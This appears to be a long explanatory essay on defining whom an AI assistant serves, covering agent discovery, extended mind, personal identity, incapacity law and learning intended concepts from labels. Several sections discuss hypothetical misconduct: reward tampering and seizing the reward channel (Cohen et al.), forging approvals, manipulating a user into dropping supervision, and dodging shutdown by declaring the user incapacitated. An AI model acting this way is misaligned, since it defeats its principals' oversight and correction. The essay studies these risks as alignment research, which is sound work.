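*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects, and looks for agents by experiment. Its example is a mouse on ice with one square to its left and one to its right. The mouse moves in the direction it chooses three times in four and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left,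 and the mouse can learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their algorithm uses the results of such experiments to label each variable as a decision, a goal or neither. This separates Alice from her keyboard better than a Markov blanket does. If typing "approve" began to delete letters, and Alice knew this, she would stop typing it, but the keyboard would still send whatever she typed.

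However, the result depends on which variables the model contains. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions. If an AI's model of Alice's office included the keystrokes but nothing that caused them, the AI could therefore mistake the keystrokes for the decision-maker. PreDCA, a proposal for defining an AI's user mathematically, uses its own method to draw an agent's boundary.

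A different problem arises in the assistance game from the first section, where the human and the robot always receive the same reward. The algorithm assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake, caused by the game breaking one of their assumptions, and hope to correct it. For now, the algorithm cannot distinguish an assistant from its principal when they share a goal completely, as the designers of assistance games intend.

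### An implant, a phone and an assistant

The four criteria give different results for three things that Alice might rely on.

| Criterion | A brain implant that stores memories | A phone full of notes | An AI that drafts most of her messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers's features | Inside, if she relies on it as she does on memory | Inside, if she wrote or accepted the notes and uses them constantly | Inside only if she accepts the drafts automatically |
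| Markov blanket | Inside a boundary at her skin, outside one around her living tissue | Inside a boundary at the phone's network connection, outside one at her hands | Inside a boundary around both of them, outside one at her keyboard |
| Critch's boundary | Probably inside, so a wireless update can be infiltration | Unclear, because the phone could count as viscera or as environment | Unclear, because the two could form one decision-making system |
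| Kenton and colleagues' test | Not an agent by itself | Not an agent by itself | An agent if its training counts, and perhaps the same agent as Alice |

The implant seems the easiest to count as part of Alice, but if it is, a routine update by its manufacturer changes her and should require her consent. The contents of her phone have to be considered separately, because it may hold her own resolutions next to messages from strangers. If the assistant is allowed to edit only the environment, it has to determine which notes on the phone are part of Alice.

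Whether an AI assistant passes the causal test depends on what one counts as part of it. Kenton and colleagues note that an installed thermostat wouldn't adapt if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they expected this. They therefore count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent, and they treat a trained AI with a fixed policy the same way.

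*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) applies Clark and Chalmers's conditions to language models. Otto doesn't check his notebook, but a language model's output needs checking, so someone who uses a model well is consulting it, not extending her mind. The paper instead adopts Hernández-Orallo and Vold's category of "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic acceptance. It warns that such systems can weaken the skills they extend, make people dependent and manipulate them. Under Clark and Chalmers's conditions, Alice's assistant would become part of her mind once she stopped reading its drafts carefully. An assistant whose objective rewarded having its words count as hers would therefore have an incentive to discourage her from reading them.

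In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition. Otto maintains his own notebook, but a company maintains Alice's assistant and could change it overnight.

In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) argue that the older conditions work for passive tools but not for tools that contribute something of their own. A smart racket that corrects a player's stroke may feel like part of the arm even though it partly steers the shot. They use *midtention* for cases where a machine's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and the person keeps some sense of being its author. Something similar happens when a speaker searching for a word adopts a colleague's suggestion, such as "abstruse".

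Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo place cases of AI-assisted writing on a scale of depth. Asking for a whole letter and receiving one is like a conversation with somebody else. Midtention happens when the machine supplies words inside a sentence that the person is still forming. Alice's assistant might therefore be outside her when it drafts a letter and partly inside her when it completes her sentence. But they also note that people may adopt suggestions out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower, so Alice's acceptance of a word is weak evidence that she would have chosen it herself.

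Other writers care less about whether a tool does the same job as the brain. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who think a tool can extend thought by adding something the brain lacks. Their view makes it easier to count the assistant as part of Alice's thinking, including when that thinking goes wrong. The paper itself treats some delusions of chatbot users as distributed between the person and the machine. If Alice had such a delusion, an AI that served the combined system might protect it, even though Alice, on her own, would have wanted to lose it.

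One way to keep Alice at the centre is to adopt Clark's view, discussed in *Extended Cognition and the Internet*, that human thinking can extend beyond the organism but the organism remains its core and, at present, its most active part. The same article challenges this view by describing machines whose thinking extends into people. An assistant that wrote every message and consulted Alice only when it couldn't predict her answer would fit that description quite well, and Alice would then be a component of the assistant.

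If the assistant counted as part of its principal, Alice, it could approve its own drafts and treat the approval as hers. A rule against altering the principal would also protect the assistant from correction, because retraining it or switching it off would count as altering her. The designer therefore has good reason to stipulate that the assistant is not part of the principal, even if some theory of mind would include it.

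Even if the assistant is not part of Alice, her dependence on it can still matter. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that systematically disrupting an AI that someone reasons with requires a justification in proportion to what the person loses, even if the AI only supports her thinking and isn't part of it. Alice can then object when the company replaces her assistant without warning, but the assistant still has no authority to approve draft 14 in her name.

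## Keeping track of the person through incapacity, death, brain change and uploading

Alice may keep her assistant for forty years. She will occasionally be drunk, she may develop dementia or injure her brain, and one day she will die. The assistant's designer therefore needs a rule for which earlier or later being counts as Alice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates this from the more familiar question of whether her character has changed. Friends who say Alice has been "a different person" since her divorce are talking about her character, and they assume that she still exists.

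### Four rules

Under the simplest rule, the principal is a living human animal and remains the same principal for as long as that animal lives. Olson's *An Argument for Animalism* (2003) defends the view behind this rule, that each of us is a human animal. He argues that the human animal sitting in Alice's chair is presumably thinking, since it has a working brain. If Alice were something other than that animal, two beings in the chair would be having all her thoughts. The view awkwardly implies that if surgeons moved Alice's brain into Beth's head, Beth would have a new brain and Alice would be left without one.

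Many people would rather say that Alice has moved, and a rule that follows the brain implies that she has. But her brain seems to matter only because it carries her memories and character, so another rule follows those directly. Derek Parfit is the best-known philosopher to have developed this rule.

Memory alone is too simple a test of whether someone is the same person. An old woman may remember her career as a lawyer but not the library fine she paid as a student, which she still remembered as a lawyer. By that test, she is the same person as the lawyer, and the lawyer is the same person as the student, but she is not the same person as the student, which is impossible. Philosophers therefore use chains of psychological connections. A later being is *psychologically connected* to Alice if its mental states depend, in the right way, on hers, and *psychologically continuous* with her if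 a chain of such connections joins them.

Continuity can branch. If each half of Alice's brain were transplanted into a different head, both recipients would be continuous with her, but she cannot be identical to two people. The usual solution is to say that she survives only if there is exactly one such recipient. This implies that Alice would survive if the surgeon destroyed one half but die if the surgeon saved both. Parfit concluded that people should care about continuity rather than identity, and that continuity is worth having even if the resulting person is somebody else.

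Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*, made a strong case for psychological continuity before raising a different problem for it. Two people, A and B, enter a machine that puts each one's memories and character into the other's brain. They know beforehand that the experimenter will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. A, choosing selfishly, asks for the money to go to B's body. If the experimenter instead pays the person in A's body and tortures the person in B's body, the latter, who has A's memories, will complain that he didn't choose this, so it looks as if A has moved to B's body.

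Williams then describes A's situation again, leaving B out. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. Before that, he will erase your memories, change your character and give you false memories copied from another living person. None of these changes seems to give you a reason to stop being afraid, yet together they are what the machine did to A's body.

Williams was left unsure which choice would be wise, but he thought convention could not settle it. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property after a confusing series of changes, but A can't learn from that kind of ruling whether to expect pain. A designer's position is closer to the lawyers', because the assistant has to obey somebody and an agreed answer is better than none. But Alice is in A's position when she considers whether to rely on that answer.

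AI researchers have added the *snapshot user*, the principal as they were at one fixed time, usually before the AI started running. The snapshot is attractive for a mathematical definition because nothing the AI does can change it.

| Event | Same organism | Same brain | Psychological continuity | Snapshot user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drunkenness | Still Alice | Still Alice | Still Alice | Alice on the chosen date; tonight's orders are only evidence of what she wanted |
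| Dementia | Still Alice | Still Alice, with a damaged brain | Alice while enough connections remain; unclear in the late stages | Alice before the illness |
| Death | Nobody | Nobody, unless the brain still works | Nobody, unless her mental life continues elsewhere | Alice as she was, indefinitely |
| A brain injury that changes her values | Still Alice | Still Alice | Probably still Alice, since most memories and skills remain | Alice with her old values |
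| An upload that leaves the original alive | The original | The original | The original if copying doesn't count as continuity; neither if it does and chains may not fork | Alice before the scan |

The organism, brain and continuity rules all imply that the drunk woman who types "approve" at two in the morning is Alice. The assistant may still have good reason to hold the letter until breakfast, so a designer also needs to know when the assistant should act on Alice's instructions.

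### Incapacity and death in law

The law mostly treats Alice as one person from birth to death, whatever happens to her memories. Whether she can make a particular decision is a separate question. In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, she can make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice. Her capacity can vary with the decision and the time, so after a bottle of wine she may have the capacity to order a pizza but not to sell her flat. An unwise choice doesn't prove incapacity. If a brain injury leaves her careless with money but still able to weigh what she is doing, her new wishes have the same legal force as her old ones had.

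Ordinary agency ends when the principal can no longer supervise the agent. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, an agent's authority ends when the agent has notice that the principal has died, has permanently lost capacity or has been found by a court to lack capacity. Temporary incapacity, such as drunkenness, doesn't end it. While she is well, Alice can sign a *durable power of attorney*, which lets her agent continue after she loses capacity. Under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, the agent must then follow her reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest. Even a durable power ends at her death, when an executor takes charge of her estate.

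An AI's designer could copy much of this. But the assistant shouldn't judge whether Alice has lost capacity, because it could declare her confused whenever she tried to switch it off. A doctor or a court has less to gain from the answer.

### Whether an earlier self can bind a later one

A durable power of attorney determines who acts for Alice, but her earlier and later wishes may still conflict. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a conflict in *Life's Dominion* (1993), using the case of Margo, a real patient with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy. She read mystery novels, apparently at random pages, painted much the same picture again and again, and enjoyed peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches. Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. If Margo then caught pneumonia,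 her doctors would have to choose between following the document and treating a woman who seemed to enjoy her life.

Dworkin thought they should follow the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern whether one's life goes as one believes it should. On his view, Margo could no longer form an opinion about her life as a whole, so the last opinion she formed while competent still stood.

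Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, replied that healthy people often know little about what life with dementia will be like, and that Margo could no longer reconsider her decision now that she was living with it. She thought doctors owed more to the present patient. Drawing on Parfit's work, she added that if very little connects Margo psychologically to the woman who signed, it isn't obvious why that woman should decide whether Margo lives. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later questioned Dworkin's assumption about what patients lose. She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, such as being useful to others, after they can no longer plan their lives.

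Dresser's point about information seems strongest when a directive is old and vague. It is weaker if Alice wrote her directive after nursing her mother through the same disease. Dworkin's position resembles the snapshot rule, but his snapshot dates from the principal's last competent judgement, which could come decades after a date a designer chose in advance.

Legal systems differ on when a patient's earlier instructions still apply. In England, an advance refusal of treatment is not valid if the patient has since done something clearly inconsistent with it. In the Netherlands in 2016, a doctor put a sedative in the coffee of a woman with advanced dementia and then ended her life, relying on a request she had written earlier. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a doctor may act on such a request when the patient can no longer express her will, if the other legal conditions are met.

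### Predicting what a patient would choose

Many patients leave no directive, so relatives have to guess. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences about 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would use survey data to estimate what people with the patient's characteristics tend to want. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compared relying on such a predictor to relying on the bare statistical evidence that courts distrust. For example, if most people in a crowd broke in without paying, that is still a poor reason to convict any one of them.

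In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues responded to this sort of worry by proposing a *personalised* predictor. A language model would be trained further on the patient's own writing, medical records and earlier choices, so that its predictions reflected what mattered to that patient. Relatives and doctors would use it as an aid. Sharadin rejected this version too, disputing both its feasibility and its desirability.

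A model that predicts Alice's treatment choices from her messages would be hard to test. Developers can compare its predictions with what people choose while they are well, but they can't ask an unconscious patient whether a prediction was right. Alice's messages are mostly about rent, so they may reveal little about whether she would accept a ventilator. A model trained on twenty years of messages would blend the opinions of a younger and an older Alice, who might have disagreed. If her assistant had drafted most of the recent messages, the model would partly be predicting what the assistant would say instead of what Alice would.

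### Monday's order and Tuesday's order

Healthy people's earlier and later selves can also conflict. Suppose that on Monday Alice tells the assistant to show her every letter before sending it, and on Tuesday she tells it to stop showing them to her. Nearly everyone would want it to follow Tuesday's order. Harms (2024), in *5. Open Corrigibility Questions*, asks why today's principal should have priority, given that a corrigible AI also respects past orders.

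Authority can't belong only to the present Alice, because every order takes time to arrive. An assistant that obeyed only Alice as she is at this instant would never do anything. It could guess whether she still endorses what she said a minute ago, but an assistant that acts on its own estimate of her wishes may become so confident in that estimate that it ignores her when she tells it to stop.

If Tuesday's Alice has priority because she knows more, then the assistant could refuse a request today because Alice might change her mind tomorrow. People usually know more as time passes, though they also forget things, so Wednesday's Alice will probably know more than Tuesday's. Harms leaves open whether an order the AI expects to receive should carry any weight.

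A narrower version of this answer relies on the fact that on Tuesday Alice can know what she ordered on Monday and mean to cancel it, whereas on Monday she couldn't know what she would order on Tuesday. Lawyers use similar reasoning to explain why a later statute overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it. But the assistant should still do as Alice asked on Tuesday even if she had completely forgotten Monday's order.

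A better answer is that Alice must remain able to correct the assistant. She would lose that ability if an earlier order could permanently override a later one, so the later order must take effect eventually, though not necessarily at once. An assistant that took an hour to adopt new orders could still be corrigible, but one that took a century could not. Counting orders like votes also fails, because if Alice had asked to see her letters on 364 mornings and then changed her mind, she would have to give the new order 365 times before it outnumbered the old one.

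It seems right that the assistant serves Alice, a person who exists on both days, and not a series of momentary Alices, but that doesn't determine which order to follow when hers conflict. Alice needs to be able to make corrections, so the assistant should follow her latest order. This rule works for one person at least, but it would give the wrong result with a committee. If four directors vote to send a letter and a fifth then votes against it, the assistant shouldn't side with the fifth. It has to combine the votes that belong to one decision before it compares that decision with earlier ones.

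Now suppose the assistant changed what Alice wants. For months it sent her so many trivial drafts that she came to hate checking them, and on Tuesday she sincerely told it to stop showing them to her. She knows more than she did on Monday, remembers Monday's order and can still give a new one. All the answers above appear to support obeying her. An assistant that did better without supervision would therefore have a reason to turn Alice into someone who didn't want to supervise it.

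A defender of the answer about correction could reply that Alice isn't freely correcting an assistant that has shaped her wishes. That is plausible, but it requires a way to tell manipulation from ordinary influence. Harms lists this as an open problem and asks whether learning facts can even be clearly separated from changing values. One possible test compares Alice's values with those she would have had if the assistant had done nothing. This test would count the trivial drafts against the assistant, but also a good conversation about philosophy. It would even discourage the assistant from protecting her against a swindler who was about to change her values. Comparing with a single minute of inactivity reduces that last problem, but it could miss slow manipulation, because each comparison would start from an Alice whom the assistant had already changed.

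English law deals with a human version of this by shifting the burden of proof. When someone makes a large and puzzling gift to an adviser they trust, a court may presume undue influence unless there is evidence against it, such as proof that the giver took independent advice. Alice's assistant could likewise keep showing her its letters until she had discussed Tuesday's order with someone outside its influence. This delay should apply only to orders that reduce her control. An order to stop should take effect immediately, whatever led her to give it.

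### Uploading

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered whether a person could survive *uploading*, the transfer of a mind to a computer. Suppose a clinic scans Alice's brain without harming it and runs a working model of it on a computer. Alice then walks home, so the digital being seems to be somebody else. If the scan had destroyed her brain instead, the digital being would have been the same, and it is hard to see how her death could have made that being Alice.

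Chalmers also gives an argument for survival. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of Alice's brain each month with electronic parts that do the same job. She carries on with her life and notices no difference. There seems to be no month in which she died, so she has apparently survived even after a hundred months, when her brain is entirely electronic. She could presumably also survive the same replacement in a hundred minutes, and the faster it goes, the more it resembles a destructive scan.

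Neither argument is decisive. Someone who accepts continuity without forks can reply to the first that it matters whether a rival exists. Someone who thinks Alice is an organism can reply to the second that she ceases to exist at some point during the process, even if nobody can say when. Chalmers regards gradual uploading as the safest kind.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if copied mental states count as continuity, and a person stops existing when she forks into two, then copying Alice's brain state into another brain would kill her without physically affecting her. It would be odd for her assistant to stop taking her orders for that reason. A designer can avoid this by keeping the living woman as the principal and giving any copy, including an upload, no authority unless she grants it.

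Brain emulation has made most progress with small animals. In 2024, the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simplified simulation that predicted how the fly responds to tastes. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections, along with recordings from some 75,000 of its neurons. In 2026, the company Eon Systems linked a fly brain model to a simulated body. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram doesn't fully show how strongly they affect one another or how learning changes those effects. A company could therefore sell a rough imitation of Alice long before anyone could make a faithful one, and her friends might struggle to tell which they were talking to.

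### Serving Alice after her death

A cautious assistant might finish the simple tasks Alice had already given it, tell somebody that it no longer had a principal and then shut down. If the user is defined as a snapshot of Alice on a certain date, there is no such stopping point, because an AI could go on serving the wishes she had then forever. The law has traditionally been wary of such lasting control by the dead. Under the old common-law rule against perpetuities, a gift of property failed if it might take effect more than 21 years after the death of everyone relevant who was alive when the gift was made.

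*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI as capable as people could make it feasible for control to last much longer. Writing preserves too little for this, since nobody can work out from the Bible what its writers would have thought about technologies they never imagined. But an emulation of Alice's brain could answer new questions. Without an emulation, an AI could spend years asking her about difficult cases while she was alive, then use her answers and other records to predict what she would have wanted.

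An instruction could be stored reliably by keeping several copies. Suppose three computers each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of corruption. The chance that at least two fail is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 per cent, and more copies reduce it further. The harder problem is that the AI's own values might change as it learned. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a fresh copy of the original AI for each important decision, or presenting the background to several copies of the AI in different ways and letting them discuss what to do.

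These methods protect against random errors much better than against a mistake that all the copies share. If the original AI misunderstood what Alice meant by looking after her family, every fresh copy would misunderstand it too. The paper is also less confident about keeping an AI's motives stable than about storing information. It notes that a very conservative institution could prevent its AIs from encountering arguments that might change their values, even if this halted progress in philosophy. Doing so could keep Alice's AI from considering arguments that she would have found convincing.

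*AGI and Lock-in* also considers an institution that resists every change except those from approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. Alice could do something similar on a small scale by naming her niece as her successor, with the power to amend or cancel her instructions. After Alice's death, the assistant would again have a living principal who could tell it when it had misunderstood those instructions.

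## Teaching the AI whom it serves by labelled examples

Once the designer has decided who counts as Alice, the assistant still has to learn it. When nobody can define a concept exactly, programmers often teach it to a program with labelled examples. Alice's engineer could collect a thousand drafts, ask her to mark the ones she wants sent, and train the assistant to find what the marked drafts have in common. But the assistant could learn any of several common features, because Alice wanted those drafts sent, she typed "approve" for them, and the log recorded it.

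Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes this problem using an AI that has to get a strawberry onto a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, User1 puts various objects on the pedestal, and User2 presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Each press labels the scene as a good example. Later the AI has to produce such scenes itself.

The two users mean the strawberry, but the label comes from the last step in a series of events. A farm grows the strawberry, User1 carries it to the pedestal, and User2 sees it, recognises it and presses the button. The labels also fit the concepts "something User2 takes for a strawberry" and "anything that makes the button go down". An AI that learned one of these concepts might make a plastic strawberry to fool User2, or build a small robot to press the button. Giving a User3 an override button would only add another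 person for the AI to fool or get around.

### What ten slips are worth

User2 sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. Facts about strawberries don't explain this label, and neither do her opinions, since she never thought the scarf was a strawberry. A concept that refers to the button does explain it. That concept also takes account of everything that affects the button, including strawberries, whereas a concept that refers to strawberries can't take account of banana peels.

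The size of this advantage can be worked out in bits. If a hypothesis gave probability p to a label that then occurred, that label costs the hypothesis log₂(1/p) bits, so surprises are expensive. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, 10 of them slips, and the AI knows each time what User2 thought and whether the button went down. On one hypothesis, the labels follow her judgement with a 1 per cent chance of error. Its cost is:

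990 × log₂(1/0.99) + 10 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 14.4 + 66.4 ≈ 81 bits

On the other hypothesis, the labels follow the button without exception, so no bits are needed to describe exceptions. A common way to weigh simplicity against fit is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to state it. The button hypothesis therefore ends up more probable unless it takes over 81 bits more to state, which is about ten characters of ordinary text. If the AI's world model already includes the button, referring to it probably takes far fewer bits.

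The advantage shrinks if the AI sees less. Suppose it can't see the button but can see the floor, where there was a peel on 20 occasions, and User2 slipped on half of those occasions. Predicting whether User2 slipped then takes one bit each time there was a peel, which leaves an advantage of 61 bits. Collecting more labels makes the problem worse. With 10,000 labels and the same rate of slips, the original advantage grows to 808 bits, while the difference in complexity stays the same. More careful labelling helps, because a single slip in 1,000 labels gives an advantage of only about 11 bits.

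Perfect labels would remove the advantage, but the two hypotheses would then fit equally well. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind against measurements, but they have no measurement of sunshine. The AI might learn to report its own best guess about the sunshine, or whatever answer the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not rule out strategies that usually work or strategies that examine the AI's internal workings.

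Yudkowsky adds that the problem may appear late. An AI that understands fruit but not people will seem to have learned the right concept. A concept involving User2's psychology will begin to fit the labelled examples better only when the AI understands her well enough.

### An experiment that misleads

The AI could try to find out whether the labels follow User2's judgement or the button by pressing the button itself when User2 can see that the pedestal is empty. If the labels follow her judgement, a positive label has a 1 per cent chance of appearing. If they follow the button, it is certain to appear. The positive label does appear, so each press adds 6.6 bits of evidence that the labels follow the button. Twenty presses add about 133 bits, more than all ten slips did.

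The AI has reasoned correctly from its two hypotheses but moved further from what its users meant, because the experiment bypassed the person whose opinion the button was supposed to convey. An AI that understood this would ignore labels it had produced itself. But that AI would already know that the labels were messages from User2, which is what the training was supposed to teach it.

### The magic box

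In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed a more general argument, mainly about agents that choose their actions to maximise reward. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer gives it to the agent as a reward. The designers have therefore made no mistake about what is good.

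All the agent's past rewards match both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. The agent can test which number determines its reward by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so it abandons the hypothesis about the box and starts maximising the number the camera sees.

Cohen explained the assumptions behind the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. There are six:

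- the agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would;
- it plans rationally under uncertainty and recognises when information is worth having;
- it doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended;
- it can experiment cheaply;
- some of the actions open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward;
- it can beat weaker opponents, including people, wherever winning is possible.

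The first four assumptions lead to the experiment with the piece of paper, and the last two make the result dangerous. Cohen and Hutter point out in The Conversation that the agent could always use more energy to protect its camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. People need some of that energy to stay alive.

The assumption about bias seems the most open to question, and Cohen thinks it fails for some agents. For a program that only plays chess, "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that records wins. But Alice's assistant has to understand computers to do its job, so a hypothesis about the log adds little complexity. It could also test that hypothesis at little risk by forging an approval for one unimportant letter.

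One of the interviewers suggested putting paper in front of the camera a few times during training and signalling to the agent that the number on the paper wasn't its real reward. Cohen replied that the signal would have to reach the agent somehow, for example through a button that people press when a reward is wrong. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward matches what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He thought enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too implausible for the agent to consider, and he wanted researchers to investigate this.

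### Cohen's doubts about the alternatives

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also reviewed several designs that might avoid the problem. One is a *myopic* agent, which pursues only rewards in the near future, so experiments would take up too much of the time it has to earn them. Cohen is unsure how far ahead such an agent could safely look. If it is designed to pursue only the next hour's rewards, it might also break the clock that marks the end of the hour.

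An *imitation learner* does what it predicts a person would do. Cohen likes this option best because no person has ever taken over the world, but developers may want AI that outperforms people. *Quantilization* is meant to provide this by imitating only the best actions a person might take, such as the top tenth. This can be dangerous because the AI's predictions are imperfect. If it gives a one-in-a-million chance to an action no person would take, merely because it can't rule the action out, choosing from the best trillionth could select that action.

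A *risk-averse* agent judges each plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts, and asks a human mentor to act when every plan looks bad. Cohen helped develop a theoretical version and thinks it would avoid drastic new actions, but he was having trouble getting a practical version to work.

His doubt about *inverse reinforcement learning* matters most for Alice, because assistance games build on this method. The AI receives no reward signal and instead infers a person's goals from their actions. Although this seems to make the person the referent from the start, some machine has to record the person's actions and pass them to the AI. The AI can therefore suppose that the person acted either to bring about good results or to get human-like actions entered into the machine. The second hypothesis would give it a reason to seize the machine and keep entering such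 actions itself.

Cohen acknowledges that an AI might find this hypothesis less plausible than the corresponding one about reward. But it isn't absurd in Alice's case, because when she types "approve" she does intend the word to reach the log, though her further purpose is to get her letter sent. Assistance games avoid this difficulty only because they don't model the keyboard.

### Whether a trained AI would care about reward

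In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) rejects Cohen's first assumption. Cohen assumes that the agent will try to work out where its reward comes from, because it is trying to maximise reward. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce agents that try to maximise reward, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and these need not be about reward.

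Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot's network is processing information about rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later discovers the button, it has little reason to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons and less rubbish would end up in the bin. Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by pointing out that if the robot earns reward exactly when it clears up, training selects for clearing up just as strongly.

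Cohen responds that some tasks require an agent to discover its goal as it goes along. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should be doing. It can then interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation reward. In Cohen's terms, Turner's robot has an enormous bias towards the intended hypothesis, and designers would need a reason to expect such a bias.

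Turner limited his argument to methods that adjust a network without giving it a separate model of its environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern disagreed and thought reward was the target for a broad range of algorithms. In a later essay on the TurnTrout site, Turner withdrew one of his arguments, that an AI wouldn't know about reward early enough in training for reward-seeking to become its main goal. Language models are trained on text about reward before training with reward begins, so the later training can strengthen thoughts about it. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce an AI that would reliably choose reward over finishing its task if it couldn't have both.

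*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) found that as training went on, an OpenAI model increasingly behaved in the ways it believed its grader rewarded. The paper's measure doesn't show whether the model valued approval for its own sake.

Turner is right that nobody can infer an AI's goal from the definition of reinforcement learning. This is only partly reassuring for Alice. Her assistant already understood logs and approvals when training on her letters began, so that training may have strengthened computations about her wishes, the log or both.

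### Reward as evidence

In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that an agent may pay close attention to its reward signal without having that signal as its goal. His main subject is reward in people and other animals. He compares it to vision, in which a signal from the retina helps the brain estimate how far away a tree is. The estimate is about the tree, so somebody who wants to reach the tree gains nothing by altering the light that enters their eyes. He argues that a reward signal is likewise evidence about a hidden quantity, which he calls *basic value*.

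In his mathematical version, an unknown parameter θ determines basic value. The agent assigns a probability to each possible θ and updates it whenever a signal arrives. A signal the agent has forged carries no information about θ, so forging one would only mislead it. With enough experience, the agent's beliefs converge on the true θ if its model is well specified and the signals aren't systematically misleading. For example, they won't converge on the true θ if θ favours healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar.

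This amounts to denying Cohen's assumption about bias. De Font-Reaulx's agent is certain from the start that its signals are about something other than themselves. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that no observation could teach an agent this, so a designer would have to build it in. The designer would also have to exclude the wrong candidates from the possible values of θ. If one of them made the log itself valuable, a forged approval would be a success under that value rather than bad evidence.

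In a forum comment, paul dfr suggests that doubt about the signal would also make an agent reluctant to take irreversible actions, since it might later learn that it had misunderstood what was valuable. This reluctance would be useful, but it wouldn't prevent the experiment with the paper, which the agent can reverse by taking the paper away.

### Changing how the AI learns from labels

Yudkowsky considers three remedies that keep the labelled examples. *Conservatism* means staying as close as possible to the examples that were labelled positive. If User1 always bought strawberries from one supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand from the same shop. Nearly all the positive examples included a real strawberry, a User2 who recognised it and a pressed button. An AI that tried to reproduce all three would have no reason to use a robot that only pressed the button, even if it never learned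 which of the three its users meant. But if Alice's assistant were conservative, it might refuse approval that she dictated after breaking her wrist, and an AI that copied positive examples closely might also copy the scarf.

The AI could instead describe an ambiguous case and ask about it. Alice's assistant might ask whether it should send a letter if she typed "reject" and the log read "approved". It would learn more from her answer than from a thousand ordinary labels, because such cases seldom arise on ordinary days. Nobody would have to forge anything, as they would to stage the case. However, her answer would reach the assistant through the same keyboard and log, so an assistant that already served the log would have no reason to care what she meant. The assistant also has to describe the alternatives honestly, and by a theorem of Friedl and colleagues, feedback on its behaviour can't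 guarantee that it will.

The remaining remedy is to limit what the AI may learn. The designers could require it to learn a simple relation between the objects on the pedestal and the labels, and forbid any relation that passes through User2's mind or the force on the button. Entrants in a competition on getting AIs to report what they know also suggested limiting what a network may depend on, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* groups the main proposals by their counterexamples.

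Yudkowsky worries that the AI might reintroduce the forbidden concept indirectly, by describing the strawberry's surface in such detail that the description amounted to a model of what fools User2. He suggests freezing the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough, or designing the algorithm to keep everything it infers about User2 in one place, and he thinks this might be feasible. A fixed penalty wouldn't be enough, because enough labels would outweigh it. For example, a 200-bit penalty on concepts about the button would outweigh the 81 bits from 1,000 labels but not the 808 bits from 10,000.

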